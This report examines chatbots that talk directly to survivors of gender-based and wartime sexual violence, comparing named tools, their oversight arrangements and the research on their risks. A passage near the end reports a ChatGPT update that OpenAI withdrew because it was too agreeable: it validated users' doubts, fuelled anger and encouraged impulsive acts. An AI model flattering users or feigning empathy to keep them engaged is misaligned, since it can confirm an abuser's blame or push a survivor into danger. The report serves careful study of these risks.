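# Direct contact between AI systems and survivors of gender-based and conflict-related sexual violence, and its oversight

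## Who survivors are, what help they seek, and what direct contact with an AI system means

Survivors of gender-based violence, including sexual violence in war, use chatbots to ask whether what happened to them was a crime, what rights they have and what to do next. Some of these chatbots were built for survivors, while others are general-purpose, such as ChatGPT. Often no other person sees an answer before the survivor does. People who work with survivors disagree about whether this should be allowed and, if so, under what supervision.

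A survivor, here, is a person who has lived through such violence. Laws and court documents usually say "victim".

### The violence and its scale

Gender-based violence (GBV) is a broader term than conflict-related sexual violence. *The Inter-Agency Minimum Standards for Gender-Based Violence in Emergencies Programming* (2019), published by the UN's population fund, UNFPA, for humanitarian agencies, define it as any harmful act that is committed against a person's will and based on the differences society assigns to males and females. This includes acts that cause physical, sexual or mental harm, as well as threats, coercion and confinement. Partner abuse, rape, child marriage and abuse through technology are all forms of GBV.

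According to the World Health Organization's (WHO) *Violence against women* (2026), about 840 million women and girls, or 31.6 per cent, have experienced physical or sexual violence from a partner, or sexual violence from someone else, at some point in their lives. This current global estimate is for 2023, and WHO released it in November 2025 in *Violence against women prevalence estimates, 2023*. It covers only part of GBV because it excludes psychological abuse on its own and violence against men and boys. WHO expects the true prevalence to be much higher because stigma keeps women from telling interviewers about violence.

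The UN's *Conflict-Related Sexual Violence* (2026), the Secretary-General's annual report to the Security Council, defines conflict-related sexual violence (CRSV) as rape, sexual slavery, forced prostitution, forced pregnancy, forced marriage or sexual violence of comparable gravity with a direct or indirect link to a conflict. The link may be the perpetrator's identity (often a member of an armed group or an army), the victim's identity (often a member of a persecuted minority), or circumstances such as displacement or a climate of impunity. The UN verified 9,788 cases across 21 settings in 2025, 112 per cent more than in the previous report, according to the accompanying fact sheet (UN, 2026). Most victims were women and girls. Most of the reported attacks on men and boys took place in detention.

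The figure of 9,788 counts only the cases that UN staff could check, so it does not estimate how much of this violence there is. The UN has specialist advisers for that work in only 9 of the more than 20 settings. In the Central African Republic alone, humanitarian service providers registered 10,385 cases of sexual violence reportedly committed by armed groups, more than the UN verified worldwide. The UN mission there documented cases affecting 487 people. Better counting is unlikely to explain all of the rise from 2024, because the UN's access and funding shrank in 2025.

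### What help a survivor may need, and by when

Safety comes first because disclosure (telling someone, or something such as an AI system, about the violence) can lead to more violence. According to the UNFPA standards, women and girls who disclose an attack often face reprisals from the perpetrator, from people who protect him or from their own families. A helper therefore tries to find out whether the survivor is in danger now, whether she can go home, and who else might read her messages.

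Some medical care after a sexual assault has a time limit. WHO's *Responding to intimate partner violence and sexual violence against women* (2013) advises health workers to consider offering post-exposure prophylaxis, a course of drugs that can prevent HIV infection, to women who arrive within 72 hours of an assault, and to start it as soon as possible. The limit for emergency contraception is five days, according to the WHO care pathway in the International Planned Parenthood Federation's *Sexual and gender-based violence*. These limits may change, because WHO announced in its *Call for input from victim-survivors of violence against women* (2026) that it was updating the 2013 guidelines. Injuries and other sexually transmitted infections also need treatment.

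The psychological effects range from acute stress and sleeplessness to post-traumatic stress disorder, depression and suicidal behaviour, according to WHO's *Clinical management of rape and intimate partner violence survivors* (2024), a guide for health workers in humanitarian emergencies. Some survivors need a specialist, but many at first need someone who listens and does not blame them.

Legal help covers questions such as whether to report, whom to report to, and what happens to the survivor if she does. A general statement of the law (legal information) can answer some of these questions, but others need a person to apply the law to her facts (legal advice). The consequences for survivors can last for years after a trial. In March 2025 Guinea's president pardoned Moussa Dadis Camara, a former head of state whom a court had sentenced to 20 years over a 2009 massacre and mass rape. The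 UN reports that victims then feared for their safety, particularly because the authorities had done too little to protect their testimony.

Survivors may also seek reparation, meaning compensation, services or acknowledgement for the harm. Guinea has compensated 185 victims of sexual violence from a single massacre. Iraq has approved 1,341 applications from Yazidi, Turkmen, Shabak and Christian survivors of sexual violence under a national law. Colombia's National Victims' Unit awarded reparations to 1,169 people. Each scheme has its own rules on who qualifies, and survivors can't apply to a scheme they haven't heard of.

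Survivors have these needs at different times. Colombia's Victims' Unit recorded cases of CRSV affecting 4,113 people in 2025, but only 753 of those cases had happened that year. A tool for survivors would have to help both someone who has 20 hours left to start preventive HIV drugs and someone who wants to know, a decade later, whether she can still register as a victim.

### Why many never ask

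Much of survivors' silence comes from shame and fear of retaliation, and much of the rest comes from having no one to ask for help. In the Central African Republic, funding cuts reduced GBV services by more than 70 per cent across the 65 localities in the humanitarian plan. In Afghanistan, more than 400 health facilities had closed by July 2025, and male officials handle most GBV complaints. Elsewhere, survivors live far from the nearest competent authority and have no legal aid. Indigenous women in Colombia face language barriers and mistrust institutions. Male survivors tend to speak of "torture" and leave out the sexual violence, which limits their access to specialized services. These findings all come from the UN report.

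Mandatory reporting laws can also deter survivors from seeking help. In some countries, these laws require certain professionals to report rape or other violence to the authorities, whatever the survivor wishes, so a woman who wants treatment but no police case may avoid the clinic altogether. *Enabling access or automating empathy* (Spencer and Masboungi, 2025), a study of chatbots for GBV survivors in conflicts by an AI governance researcher and a child protection specialist at UNICEF, describes this obstacle among others. It also cites research in which people seemed more willing to disclose sensitive matters to a chatbot when they believed it was confidential. Some survivors who are deterred from seeking help from people may therefore turn to chatbots. But using a chatbot requires a phone, electricity, some ability to read and usually a connection, and in many families a husband or brother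 checks the phone.

### The survivor-centred approach

The survivor-centred approach is a settled ethical rule in GBV work. The survivor decides what happens, and the helper supports her choices. The reasoning is that violence takes control away from a person, so a helper who imposes even a sensible plan may repeat the experience. The UNFPA standards divide the approach into four guiding principles.

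Safety means the physical and emotional safety of the survivor, her children and the people who help her, and it takes priority over everything else. Confidentiality means that nobody shares any part of her story without her informed consent, subject to limits such as mandatory reporting. Respect means that helpers believe her, do not judge her and accept her decisions, including a decision to refuse help. Non-discrimination means that she gets proper help regardless of age, disability, ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation or similar characteristics, which in practice requires services adapted to these differences.

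The same standards count "providing full information to survivors" as part of the approach. A chatbot therefore breaches this principle when it makes an error of omission, meaning that its answer is true but leaves out something the survivor needs to stay safe or keep a right.

The standards date from 2019 and are written for human helpers. Under them, agencies should train their staff, have them sign confidentiality commitments, obtain consent before every service and hold conversations in private, with women talking to women. Some of these requirements, such as asking for consent, carry over easily to software, but others have no obvious equivalent. For example, a chatbot cannot tell who is sitting next to the user, so it cannot confirm that the conversation is private.

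### How the two kinds of chatbot work

A scripted chatbot follows a decision tree. The user presses a button or types a message, the program matches the choice or the keywords against a fixed list, and it displays the text that its makers wrote for that branch. Spencer and Masboungi give the example of myPlan, which its makers designed with survivors to help people facing partner violence make safety decisions. The makers of a scripted chatbot can read everything it will display before they release it, but it can still mislead. Its phone numbers go out of date, and it may match a message to the wrong branch, which is a real danger when survivors describe rape in euphemisms.

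A language-model chatbot composes each answer afresh. Its core is a large language model, a program that developers have trained on vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Given the conversation so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

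P(answer) = P(fragment 1 | conversation) × P(fragment 2 | conversation, fragment 1) × …

Nothing in that product measures whether a sentence is true. True sentences often score well because the training text contains many of them, and developers train the model further to favour helpful and accurate answers. This works well for facts that thousands of documents repeat. It works less well for the filing deadline in one country's reparation law, which may appear in a handful of documents or in none. The training text does include sentences about filing deadlines in hundreds of other laws, so the model can write a similar sentence and fill in a plausible number. The result is a hallucination, a false statement that a language model presents as fact. It reads as smoothly as a true statement because the same process produces both.

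A small error about medical deadlines can mislead a survivor about which treatments she can still get. Suppose she asks, four days after a rape, whether she can still get drugs to prevent HIV. Under the WHO guidance, those drugs must be started within 72 hours, while emergency contraception can be taken within five days. If a model swapped the two deadlines, its answer would wrongly give her another day to start the HIV drugs. The answer might also omit emergency contraception, which she still has a day to take.

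Spencer and Masboungi trace such errors to flaws in training data, to fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model to a task) and to a model's limited grasp of context. They also report that some experts think these errors cannot be completely prevented without a technical breakthrough.

The usual remedy for missing or unreliable facts is retrieval, which gives the model approved documents to work from. It runs in steps:

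1. The makers collect documents they trust, such as a national protocol, the text of a law or a list of open clinics, and cut them into short passages.
2. A program turns each passage into a long list of numbers, an "embedding", in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. When a survivor asks something, the program turns her question into numbers too and finds the passages whose lists lie closest to it.
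4. The software puts those passages in front of the model together with the question and an instruction to answer only from them.
5. The model writes the answer, sometimes with a link to the passage.

Retrieval gives the model less scope to invent facts and lets developers correct a fact by replacing a document, without retraining the model. But the model still writes the final sentences, so the chatbot is not a scripted one. The search may return the law of the wrong country or a protocol that WHO has since revised. Even when the search returns the right passage, the model may leave out a crucial condition.

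### Direct interaction and the forms of oversight

Direct interaction is an exchange in which the survivor reads or hears the system's output before any person has checked it. A caseworker who asks a language model to summarize a custody law, checks the summary and then talks to her client has used AI without the client interacting with it directly. A survivor who types the same question into ChatGPT is interacting with it directly. Scripted chatbots are a borderline case because a person has checked the words, but not whether they suit the survivor who receives them. Most of the dispute concerns language-model chatbots, where nobody has checked either the words or their suitability.

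Oversight takes five main forms.

- Review before sending: a person approves each answer before it reaches the survivor.
- Live monitoring: a person watches conversations as they happen and can step in.
- Handover: the chatbot passes the conversation to a trained person, by rule or at the survivor's request.
- Log audit: a person reads stored conversations afterwards to find errors.
- Minimal oversight: the operator relies on disclaimers, automatic filters and occasional log audits, and nobody can stop an answer.

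Nearly all of these arrangements are called "human in the loop". Strictly, the term applies only when a person reviews the AI system's answers before they are sent, which is also the only arrangement that ends direct interaction between the system and the survivor. Under every other arrangement, the survivor may read a wrong answer before anyone else does.

### Three views

One view is that only staff should use AI. It can translate, search the law or draft a letter for a caseworker, but the survivor deals only with the caseworker. A second view would allow direct contact where nobody else is available. A survivor in a besieged town may have no other source of help, so the chatbot shouldn't be judged against a trained counsellor she can't reach. A third view accepts direct contact for limited tasks, such as finding an open clinic or explaining what a protection order is, provided that trained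 people are available to take over when the conversation goes beyond those tasks.

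## The chatbots survivors already talk to

### General-purpose chatbots

Some survivors confide in ChatGPT before they contact any service, but the evidence on how many is weak. Gabrielle Shaw is the chief executive of the National Association of People Abused in Childhood (NAPAC), a British charity. In The News International's *AI therapy boom*, she says that over the last six months to a year people have been contacting the charity's support line saying "I was referred to you by ChatGPT". She adds that people use ChatGPT "as a form of therapy and exploration".

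Shaw gives no count, so her impression could rest on a dozen callers or several hundred. NAPAC also hears only from survivors who contact it, not from those who asked ChatGPT and stopped there. Her remark is good evidence that ChatGPT sometimes sends survivors to a human service, but it doesn't establish how often. Experts in the same article also attribute a rise in British reports of ritualistic sexual abuse partly to survivors' use of ChatGPT, but one charity's recollection isn't enough to support that claim.

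The only survey figure comes from Holden's *Intentional By Design* (2026), an article for Our Wave, a US non-profit that runs an online community for survivors. Holden cites a nationwide survey of 645 people, including 259 survivors of sexual assault, in which at least one in four used AI chatbots to help process their experiences. That could mean a quarter of the survivors, about 65 people, or a quarter of everyone surveyed, about 161. The margin of error for a random sample of 259 would be tolerable, at roughly five percentage points either way. The larger problem is that Holden does not name the survey, so readers can't check how the researchers found their participants or what "process" covered. It might include both describing nightmares to ChatGPT and asking it whether a rape can still be reported.

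These surveys may also understate how many survivors read a language model's answers, because many people now do so without opening a chatbot. Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues point out in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) that Google Search includes answers from Gemini, that Bing includes ChatGPT, and that Reddit, where survivors have long asked strangers for help, has a chatbot called Reddit Answers. One Reddit post in their collection reads "My ex posted a pornographic video of me without my permission. Now what?" Someone who types that into a search engine may get a model's answer above the links. Holden cites a study in which people clicked through to a source only 8 per cent of the time when such a summary appeared. The study covered searchers in general, and the rate for survivors may be higher or lower.

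US support organisations already assume that survivors use chatbots. *The Safety Net Survivor's Guide to AI* (2025), from the National Network to End Domestic Violence, advises survivors who use such tools on their own and warns them that an answer can sound human and still be misleading or unsafe. None of these sources has figures on survivors of conflict-related sexual violence.

### Chatbots on a helpline's website: Ruth and Veilig Thuis

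Ruth is a language-model chatbot that the US National Domestic Violence Hotline recommends and offers on its website. The Parasol Cooperative, a non-profit whose founders include survivors, advocates and technologists, built it. Ruth covers domestic violence, human trafficking and digital exploitation, including deepfakes and sextortion, according to Parasol's press release in The National Law Review, *Ruth by The Parasol Cooperative Grabs Two Webby Nominations*. Prakash and colleagues report that Ruth runs on Anthropic's model Claude. Parasol has said little about how it adapted Claude, except that it trained Ruth on text, questions and answers, and links to partner programmes.

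The National Domestic Violence Hotline first tried the chatbot Ruth for five weeks. In an undated press release, the Hotline reports nearly 8,000 chats, more than nine times the number it had expected, and over 80,000 messages from users, or about ten per chat. Evidently, many people who visit a domestic violence website will talk to a chatbot if one is there, though the number of users is less certain because one person can start several chats.

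According to the Hotline, 78 per cent of users found Ruth's responses helpful. The release omits how many people answered that question. Users can also find an answer helpful without knowing it is wrong. When Prakash and colleagues had experts check answers about abuse through technology, Ruth did no better than general-purpose models.

People have two documented roles in Ruth's service. Hotline staff tested the safeguards before the launch, and in many of the pilot chats Ruth encouraged users to contact a live advocate when they could do so safely. The Hotline promises that Ruth will not replace its advocates, and offers Ruth on its website for times when a visitor can't reach one. In its release, the Hotline doesn't say whether anyone monitors the chats live or reads them afterwards.

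Veilig Thuis ("safe at home"), the Dutch advice and reporting centre for domestic violence and child abuse, put an AI tool on its website in September 2025. NL Times reported in *New AI chatbot launched to help people in unsafe home situations* (2025) that the chats are anonymous, that Veilig Thuis stores nothing from them, and that both victims and perpetrators can use the tool. Veilig Thuis trained it on its own research and planned to have experts and people with lived experience refine it. A state secretary described it to parliament more modestly, as an aid that uses AI to help people find the right information quickly. Neither account identifies the type of model.

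The platform with the AI tool was open day and night, while the centre's chat with staff ran mostly from nine to five, according to the state secretary's answer in the Dutch parliament's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (Tweede Kamer, 2025). The centre's own factsheet for 2025, from Veilig Thuis, gives the same division. So for its first months the tool was available at night when the staffed chat was closed, although people could still phone. Press reports confused the two services, and NL Times wrote that the AI chat was available only during office hours.

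At the launch, Veilig Thuis hoped that within a year the tool might replace human contact for some users. It is unclear whether it has, but the human service has grown substantially since then. Parliament unanimously backed €2.5 million a year to keep the staffed chat open around the clock, and staff held nearly 6,500 chats in August 2026, more than twice the July figure and over three times the monthly average for 2025, according to Hart van Nederland's *Veilig Thuis ziet forse stijging chatgesprekken* (2026). More than half of the August chats took place outside office hours. If August was typical, the new funding comes to at most about €64 for each of those chats.

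In *Veel meer mensen zoeken ’s nachts hulp via chat Veilig Thuis* (Metro, 2026), a spokesperson gives some reasons for the demand. The night-time phone line was mainly for acute danger, whereas people can bring any worry to the chat. Victims can also type silently while someone else is in the house. Neither advantage depends on AI. In a rich country, at least, a night-time chatbot competes with a human service that the state could pay for.

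### Tools from companies and charities

Aimee has no helpline of its own. Anne Wintemute and Steven Nichols launched it in the United States in January 2024, and it was helping about 10,000 people a month by that October, according to KPRC2's *AI Companion ‘Aimee Says’ provides advice, support, and comfort* (2024). It runs on OpenAI's GPT. The Aimee Says website invites survivors to learn how to describe and document coercive control, a pattern of subtle, manipulative behaviour that an abuser uses to keep power over a partner. In a testimonial there, one user credits Aimee with showing her that the abuse was real. Helping someone recognise abuse is harder than finding a shelter's phone number, because the model has to interpret one person's account of a relationship.

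The company also offers shelters and charities a version to embed in their own sites. Aimee Says pitches AI as a way to expand victim services "with zero increase to program costs". An organisation that took this literally would not pay anyone extra to read the chats, and it is unclear who, if anyone, reads them. Wintemute told Nonprofit Quarterly that one user preferred Aimee to human advocates, and that advocates can be rushed. DomesticShelters.org makes a similar case for a rival chatbot, Hope. Its page *Hope Chat AI* lists a lighter burden on an organisation's hotline among the benefits.

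In Mexico, the technology company AuraChat.Ai built OlimpIA, a WhatsApp chatbot for victims of digital sexual violence, such as people whose intimate videos were published without their consent. Its name recalls Olimpia Coral, who became an activist after this happened to her in 2013. Mexico's law against such abuse is named after her. Coral's group had been advising about 100 people a month. With OlimpIA, the number rose to more than 1,300, according to the AFP report *AI Chatbot Helps Victims of Digital Sexual Violence in Latin America* (The Globe Post, 2025). By March 2025, about six months after its launch, OlimpIA had handled over 8,000 cases, most of them in Mexico and others in Spain and at least six Latin American countries.

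OlimpIA uses several models. Some give legal help, some give psychological support, and others are filters that look for signs of danger or analyse the user's text and voice for her emotional state. A co-founder says the advice fits each country's law. Lawyers and psychologists spent months training the system, but the report does not mention a lawyer checking each answer before it is sent. This matters more for OlimpIA than for Ruth, because the report describes OlimpIA's service as legal advice, not just legal information.

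Legali AI, a US company, takes the opposite approach with Lea, an app that it says does not provide legal advice. In October 2026 the Virginia television station WTVR interviewed its founder, Irawati Puteri, who suffered abuse at 17 and had no words for it until she was 26. Users describe events in their own words, and Lea helps them recognise possible patterns of abuse and keep dated notes, messages and screenshots for a lawyer or an advocate. An encrypted vault with a PIN holds the records, a button closes the app quickly, and a disguise mode changes the app's appearance. Sean Snyder, a trauma therapist, is the clinical adviser. The team is still developing links to therapists and "resilience coaches". Neither Snyder nor Puteri describes anyone monitoring the conversations.

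Evidence is also central to Sophia, which the human rights lawyer Rhiana Spring and her organisation Spring ACT have run since December 2021. Sophia works in a web browser and on WhatsApp, Telegram and Viber, and offers a video chat for people who read poorly. A survivor can learn the signs of abuse, look up national support organisations or store photographs and threatening messages in an encrypted digital safe. The safe needs a strong password, which someone living with an abuser can't write down, so Sophia hides it inside an image that the survivor uses as her key. According to a profile by the European Investment Bank, whose institute gave Sophia a prize in 2023, more than 30,000 people had chatted with it.

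Spring says the main aim is to guide people to a human support service. A core team and about 80 volunteers work on Sophia, including survivors at every level. The profile doesn't cover whether any of them follow live chats, or whether Sophia uses a script or a language model. Sophia launched a year before ChatGPT, which suggests that it used a script, at least at first. It is available in every country, but at the time of the profile it had detailed local information for only four. Keeping such information current is expensive, and the prize money equalled half of Spring ACT's annual budget.

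South Africa's rAInbow is older still. The campaign group AI for Good, the Sage Foundation and the Soul City Institute, a social justice organisation, launched it on Facebook Messenger in about 2018 to explain rights and sources of help to victims of domestic violence. Two of its makers, writing for the news site IOL, counted 200,000 conversations with 7,000 users. That is nearly 29 per person, so a "conversation" was probably a single exchange. The makers also analysed anonymised chats and found that about 30 per cent of users thought it acceptable for a partner to check their phone. They describe doing this analysis to understand abuse, not to find wrong answers. They do not explain how rAInbow composed its replies, and it is uncertain whether it still operates. Hussain and Spencer report that another such tool, the charity Chayn's first chatbot, closed in 2020 after a three-year pilot.

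### Tools for conflict-related sexual violence

Only one of the tools here, a Telegram bot in Ukraine, serves individual survivors of CRSV. La Strada-Ukraine, which runs the country's hotline on domestic violence, trafficking and gender discrimination, built it with the Prosecutor General's Office after Russia's full-scale invasion. Its announcement, *Chatbot "Helping victims of war-related sexual violence" works in Ukraine*, describes sections on what this violence is, where to get help and how to document and report a crime. The first section matters because, as La Strada notes, many victims do not see themselves as victims, especially if the act was something other than rape or if they "consented" under threat.

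The menus offer a survivor two links. One opens the national hotline's Telegram channel for psychological support and legal advice. The other opens an online form, which she can submit anonymously to the Prosecutor General's Office. The description fits a scripted chatbot, and La Strada mentions no language model, so the risk of an invented answer is low. But the form has more serious consequences than anything in Ruth or Sophia, because it gives prosecutors what she discloses.

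La Strada's hotline received 24 appeals about sexual violence by Russian soldiers between 24 February and 30 October, apparently of 2022, while prosecutors had information on more than 150 cases. This gap helps explain why La Strada wanted a more discreet option than a phone call. La Strada gives no figures for the bot. The announcement seems to date from late 2022, and it is unclear whether the bot still works.

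The second tool, which has a different audience, is an AI assistant inside the online *Guidebook on State Obligations for Conflict-Related Sexual Violence*. The Mukwege Foundation (2025), which the Congolese gynaecologist Denis Mukwege founded to support survivors of wartime rape, announced the assistant in November 2025. It developed the assistant with Bibliothèques Sans Frontières (Libraries Without Borders) and the AI company Pleias. Users can ask what humanitarian law, human rights treaties and Security Council resolutions require of States, and the answers link to the Guidebook.

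The foundation says the assistant is for survivor movements, policymakers, researchers and lawyers, and did not announce it as a service for individuals in need. A survivors' association could use the assistant to argue that its government owes reparation. A woman who wants to know where to apply, and by when, would need national rules that a guide to international law may not contain. The release does not describe any human oversight. This matters less for advocacy than it would in a crisis service, because a movement preparing a petition has time to follow the links and ask a lawyer.

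### Who stands behind the answers

| Tool | Maker | How it produces answers | Main tasks | Human role that the makers describe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Parasol Cooperative, with the US Hotline | Language model (Claude) | Information, emotional support, referral | Staff tests before launch; suggestions to contact an advocate; monitoring not stated |
| Veilig Thuis tool | Veilig Thuis | AI of unstated type | Finding information | Refinement by experts and people with lived experience; separate staffed chat and phone line |
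| Aimee | Aimee Says | Language model (GPT) | Naming and documenting coercive control | Unclear |
| OlimpIA | AuraChat.Ai | Several AI models | Legal advice and emotional support | Training by lawyers and psychologists; monitoring not stated |
| Lea | Legali AI | AI of unstated type | Recognising abuse, keeping records | Clinical adviser; monitoring not stated |
| Sophia | Spring ACT | Not stated; probably scripted at launch | Information, referral, storing evidence | Staff and volunteers; monitoring not stated |
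| rAInbow | AI for Good, Sage Foundation, Soul City Institute | Not stated | Information on rights and help | Analysis of anonymised chats; monitoring not stated |
| La Strada bot | La Strada-Ukraine and the Prosecutor General's Office | Apparently scripted | Information, reporting a crime | Links to the national hotline; prosecutors receive the forms |
| Mukwege assistant | Mukwege Foundation, Bibliothèques Sans Frontières, Pleias | AI linked to the Guidebook | Explaining States' obligations | Not stated |

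Most of the people in the last column either train or test the tool before a survivor writes anything, or help her after she has moved on to a hotline. A chatbot that replies within seconds leaves no time for a person to review each message before it is sent. Makers could monitor conversations live or audit the logs, and some may do so without mentioning it in a press release. But survivors choosing between these tools, and charities deciding which one to recommend, have no way to find out whether they do.

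The European project IMPROVE has been more open about its work. It developed AinoAid, a domestic violence chatbot, with psychotherapists and published an evaluation, *From needs assessment to usability testing* (2025), in a research journal, where outsiders can examine its methods.

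## The view that AI should help staff and not talk to survivors

People who want AI to help caseworkers rather than talk to survivors object most to software responding when a survivor describes what happened to her. In *When the Machine Meets the Survivor*, the South African survivor service TEARS wants to "let machines manage the data and let people hold the hearts".

### The case for a person in between

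The reply a survivor gets when she first tells someone can affect whether she tells anyone else. Spencer and Masboungi cite several studies in which how individuals and institutions responded to disclosures significantly affected reporting rates. A Finnish professional interviewed for *Ethical Implications of AI-Driven Chatbots in Domestic Violence Support* (Mielismäki and Husso, 2025) feared that chatbots could have the same effect, and asked whether a survivor whose first message gets a useless reply will look for help elsewhere or give up.

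A great deal may depend on one answer, and a language-model chatbot writes each answer when it is asked, so its makers cannot check them all in advance. They can test the chatbot on thousands of invented questions, but a survivor will ask her own. A kind tone makes errors harder to catch because it can lead her to trust an answer more than its accuracy warrants. If a caseworker reads the answer first, she can discard a mistaken one before the survivor sees it.

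A caseworker can also act on what she hears. The Finnish professionals worried that a chatbot would give a survivor a phone number and leave her to do the rest when violence had already worn her down. They feared that nobody would record that the survivor had asked for help several times or check whether her children were safe. One professional with a long career still met new problems almost every day and would tell clients "let's think about it together".

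These arguments assume that the person between the AI and the survivor is competent, but survivors in the same study had met people who weren't. One said she had been hushed up and told everything would be alright. She saw enormous risks in a badly designed chatbot, but thought it would never tell her "Nonsense, try to get along", as a family counselling centre might. Another said survivors fear the authorities because officials document everything and might take their children away. A chatbot that keeps no case file would appeal to survivors with that fear. The research on first responses therefore supports giving survivors a good first response, but doesn't show who or what should give it.

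Mielismäki and Husso also have little evidence from survivors. Of the 25 people they interviewed in 2023, only five were survivors, and the rest were domestic violence professionals and criminal justice experts. Violence prevention organisations chose the survivors, who worked for them as peer supporters and were not under threat. The researchers asked for opinions about chatbots but did not test one. They concluded that chatbots could give survivors interim support and help welfare staff identify abuse, although the researchers had not interviewed frontline health and social workers.

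### Spencer and Masboungi's study

Spencer and Masboungi's November 2025 article in the *International Review of the Red Cross* gives the fullest argument against direct contact in war and humanitarian emergencies. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed experts in fields such as humanitarian aid, AI and GBV, and examined five chatbots: ChatCare, from the Kenya Red Cross Society, and the commercial products Elomia, Limbic, Woebot and Wysa. They interviewed no survivors, because they lacked the resources to do so safely and little information about pilot projects was public.

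All five chatbots offer mental health support to the general public, and none specialises in GBV. Their terms state that they are not for people in crisis, and none of the makers accepts liability for the answers. Spencer and Masboungi used them as stand-ins for the chatbots that aid agencies might deploy.

One of the two researchers posed as a GBV survivor and disclosed violence to a chatbot, which they do not name. It repeatedly failed to respond to the disclosures and displayed a message that its servers seemed to be down and she should try later. With one tester and one chatbot, the test can't show how often such failures happen. Human helplines go unanswered too, but a caseworker whose software fails can still talk to the survivor in front of her, whereas a survivor using the software alone gets no help.

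When the researchers asked Elomia's demonstration chatbot about violence and abusive behaviour, a pop-up appeared, as its makers intended, with a hotline and a statement that the app was "not sufficient" for dealing with abuse, trauma or crisis. Spencer and Masboungi call this a strong safeguard, but they worry that a survivor could find it distressing and stop looking for help, as some people do when one service refers them to another. Avoiding harm is therefore difficult for any chatbot, because it may harm a survivor by trying to help or by correctly declining to.

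The researchers found some evidence of benefit. In Britain, Limbic's tools reportedly increased referrals to specialist mental health care by 15 per cent, and by 31 per cent among people from ethnic minorities. Limbic works alongside clinicians, so this result supports chatbots that direct people to a human service. Most of the evaluations the researchers found measured anxiety, loneliness or isolation. None showed that chatbots help with trauma symptoms or crisis counselling, and the researchers found no public studies of mental health chatbots in conflicts. They accept that missing evidence is not enough to rule a chatbot out, and suspect it is missing because the technology is too new.

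Cost is another reason for doubt. One British firm said that testing a model's performance and reliability could cost about $170,000 for the first six weeks. An aid agency would have to weigh that and the cost of later monitoring against the wages of local caseworkers.

Spencer and Masboungi conclude that the risks currently outweigh the potential benefits in crises and in support for GBV survivors. They judged this from mixed evidence and did not measure the risks and benefits on a common scale. Their conclusion is most persuasive for therapy, their main subject. A chatbot that explains how to apply for a protection order may still invent a rule, but its value doesn't depend on whether software can treat trauma. They left staff-facing tools out of their analysis, so their study offers no evidence that those tools are safer.

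Spencer and Masboungi's 13 recommendations would permit direct contact under certain conditions. Chatbots should operate only where human services exist, complement those services, and refer people to them promptly and confidentially. Agencies should define what a chatbot is meant to achieve, design it with survivors, test it before launch and keep monitoring it. They should invest in languages that AI handles poorly, obtain informed consent for any use of data, and examine what else a company might gain from the conversations. The two also urge agencies to consider digital services that connect people with human providers instead of offering AI therapy.

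They reject the choice between AI and people as a "false binary", so they don't hold the staff-only view themselves, although their evidence is among the best support for it. They describe chatbots as a possible last resort for people who cannot get human care, but they would allow them only where human care exists. These statements are consistent for a survivor who lives near a clinic and is too ashamed or frightened to go, but they conflict when a survivor's clinic has closed.

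### Simulated empathy and dependence

A language model can write "I'm so sorry that happened to you" although nobody is sorry. Spencer and Masboungi call this artificial empathy and describe it as a way to keep users engaged. They attribute it to statements that programmers code, but that is closer to how a scripted chatbot works. Developers train language models by rewarding the kinds of answers that people rate highly, and people often like warmth and agreement.

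This training can go too far. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update after three days because the model had become too agreeable. OpenAI said it was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. Any of these could endanger a survivor. If she writes that perhaps she provoked her abuser, a model that agrees confirms what he has been telling her. Encouraging her plan to confront him tonight could get her hurt.

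Survivors may also gradually become dependent on a chatbot. In GBV case management, a helper works towards closing the case, either because the survivor's needs are met and her support systems work, or because she wants to stop. Companies, by contrast, tend to design chatbots for long-term use. Spencer and Masboungi argue that consistently empathetic language can raise dopamine, strengthen the user's emotional bond with the chatbot and lead to overuse. They cite no study of survivors, so the link from dopamine to dependence is speculative for this group. They also cite research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that linked excessive use to greater loneliness and emotional dependence, but this may be partly because lonely people use chatbots more. Other studies in their review found that chatbots reduced some people's loneliness.

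Simulated empathy doesn't work on everyone. A survivor in the Finnish study said that people who talk to a bot may not feel genuinely heard, because it only answers as someone programmed it to.

The charity Chayn, which has designed for survivors since 2013, recommends a warm and non-judgemental opening message because disclosure can itself be traumatic. This is a reason not to make chatbots colder. Putting a caseworker between the survivor and the AI means that the survivor's relationship is with the caseworker instead of the chatbot.

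### Chayn's Little Window

Chayn tried direct contact itself, and cautiously. In 2017 it launched Little Window, a search assistant meant to reduce the time women spend looking for information. Chayn's founder and its head of product tell the story in Hussain and Spencer (2024), *Chatbots and the Complexities of Delivering AI-enabled Support to Survivors*. (Nadine Krish Spencer of Chayn is not the Spencer of the Red Cross article.)

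Survivors took part in every stage of Little Window's design. The team scripted the conversations and gave users few chances to type freely. Little Window had a cat mascot, and its opening message indicated that no humans staffed it. When it failed to match a question at the start of a conversation, it told the user that it covered only domestic abuse, divorce and asylum, and offered options.

The chat logs showed that people were using Little Window as a crisis service, which Chayn had tried to prevent. They ignored or overlooked the opening message, and Hussain and Spencer suggest that this may show how desperate they were to talk to someone. This use led to an "alarmingly high error rate", and users who may already have been panicking became visibly frustrated. Hussain and Spencer don't publish the error rate or how many people used the chatbot this way.

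Chayn closed its chatbot in 2020 because it lacked the resources to keep improving the service and thought it unfair to leave it as it was. By 2024 Chayn was offering one-to-one chats with a trained team in 14 languages. It generally advised anyone planning a domestic violence chatbot, "Don't do it", but still thought chatbots were useful for guiding people through structured information.

Some of Little Window's problems would be smaller today. Survivors ask why their husband hurts them, or for excuses to stop a boyfriend forcing them to have sex, and rarely type "I am facing domestic abuse". Some mix languages, and speakers of Arabic, Hindi, Urdu and Bangla often switched to English to describe rape. Current language models handle such messages much better than a mostly scripted program from 2017, at least in widely used languages. But better comprehension doesn't stop people from bringing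 a crisis to a search assistant, and fluent replies probably make it easier to forget that they aren't talking to a person.

Platformer's *These founders realized their bot was unsafe — and actually shut it down* describes a similar surprise for Luke Whiting and a friend, who built a very different chatbot and wanted only to entertain their users. Among thousands of messages, they found some from people close to homelessness, people with thoughts of self-harm and a small group who chatted incessantly.

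Little Window also had a problem that vetting answers in advance could not solve. Chayn had planned and scripted the chatbot's replies, but it still failed the people who needed it most, because many users wanted a conversation with a person.

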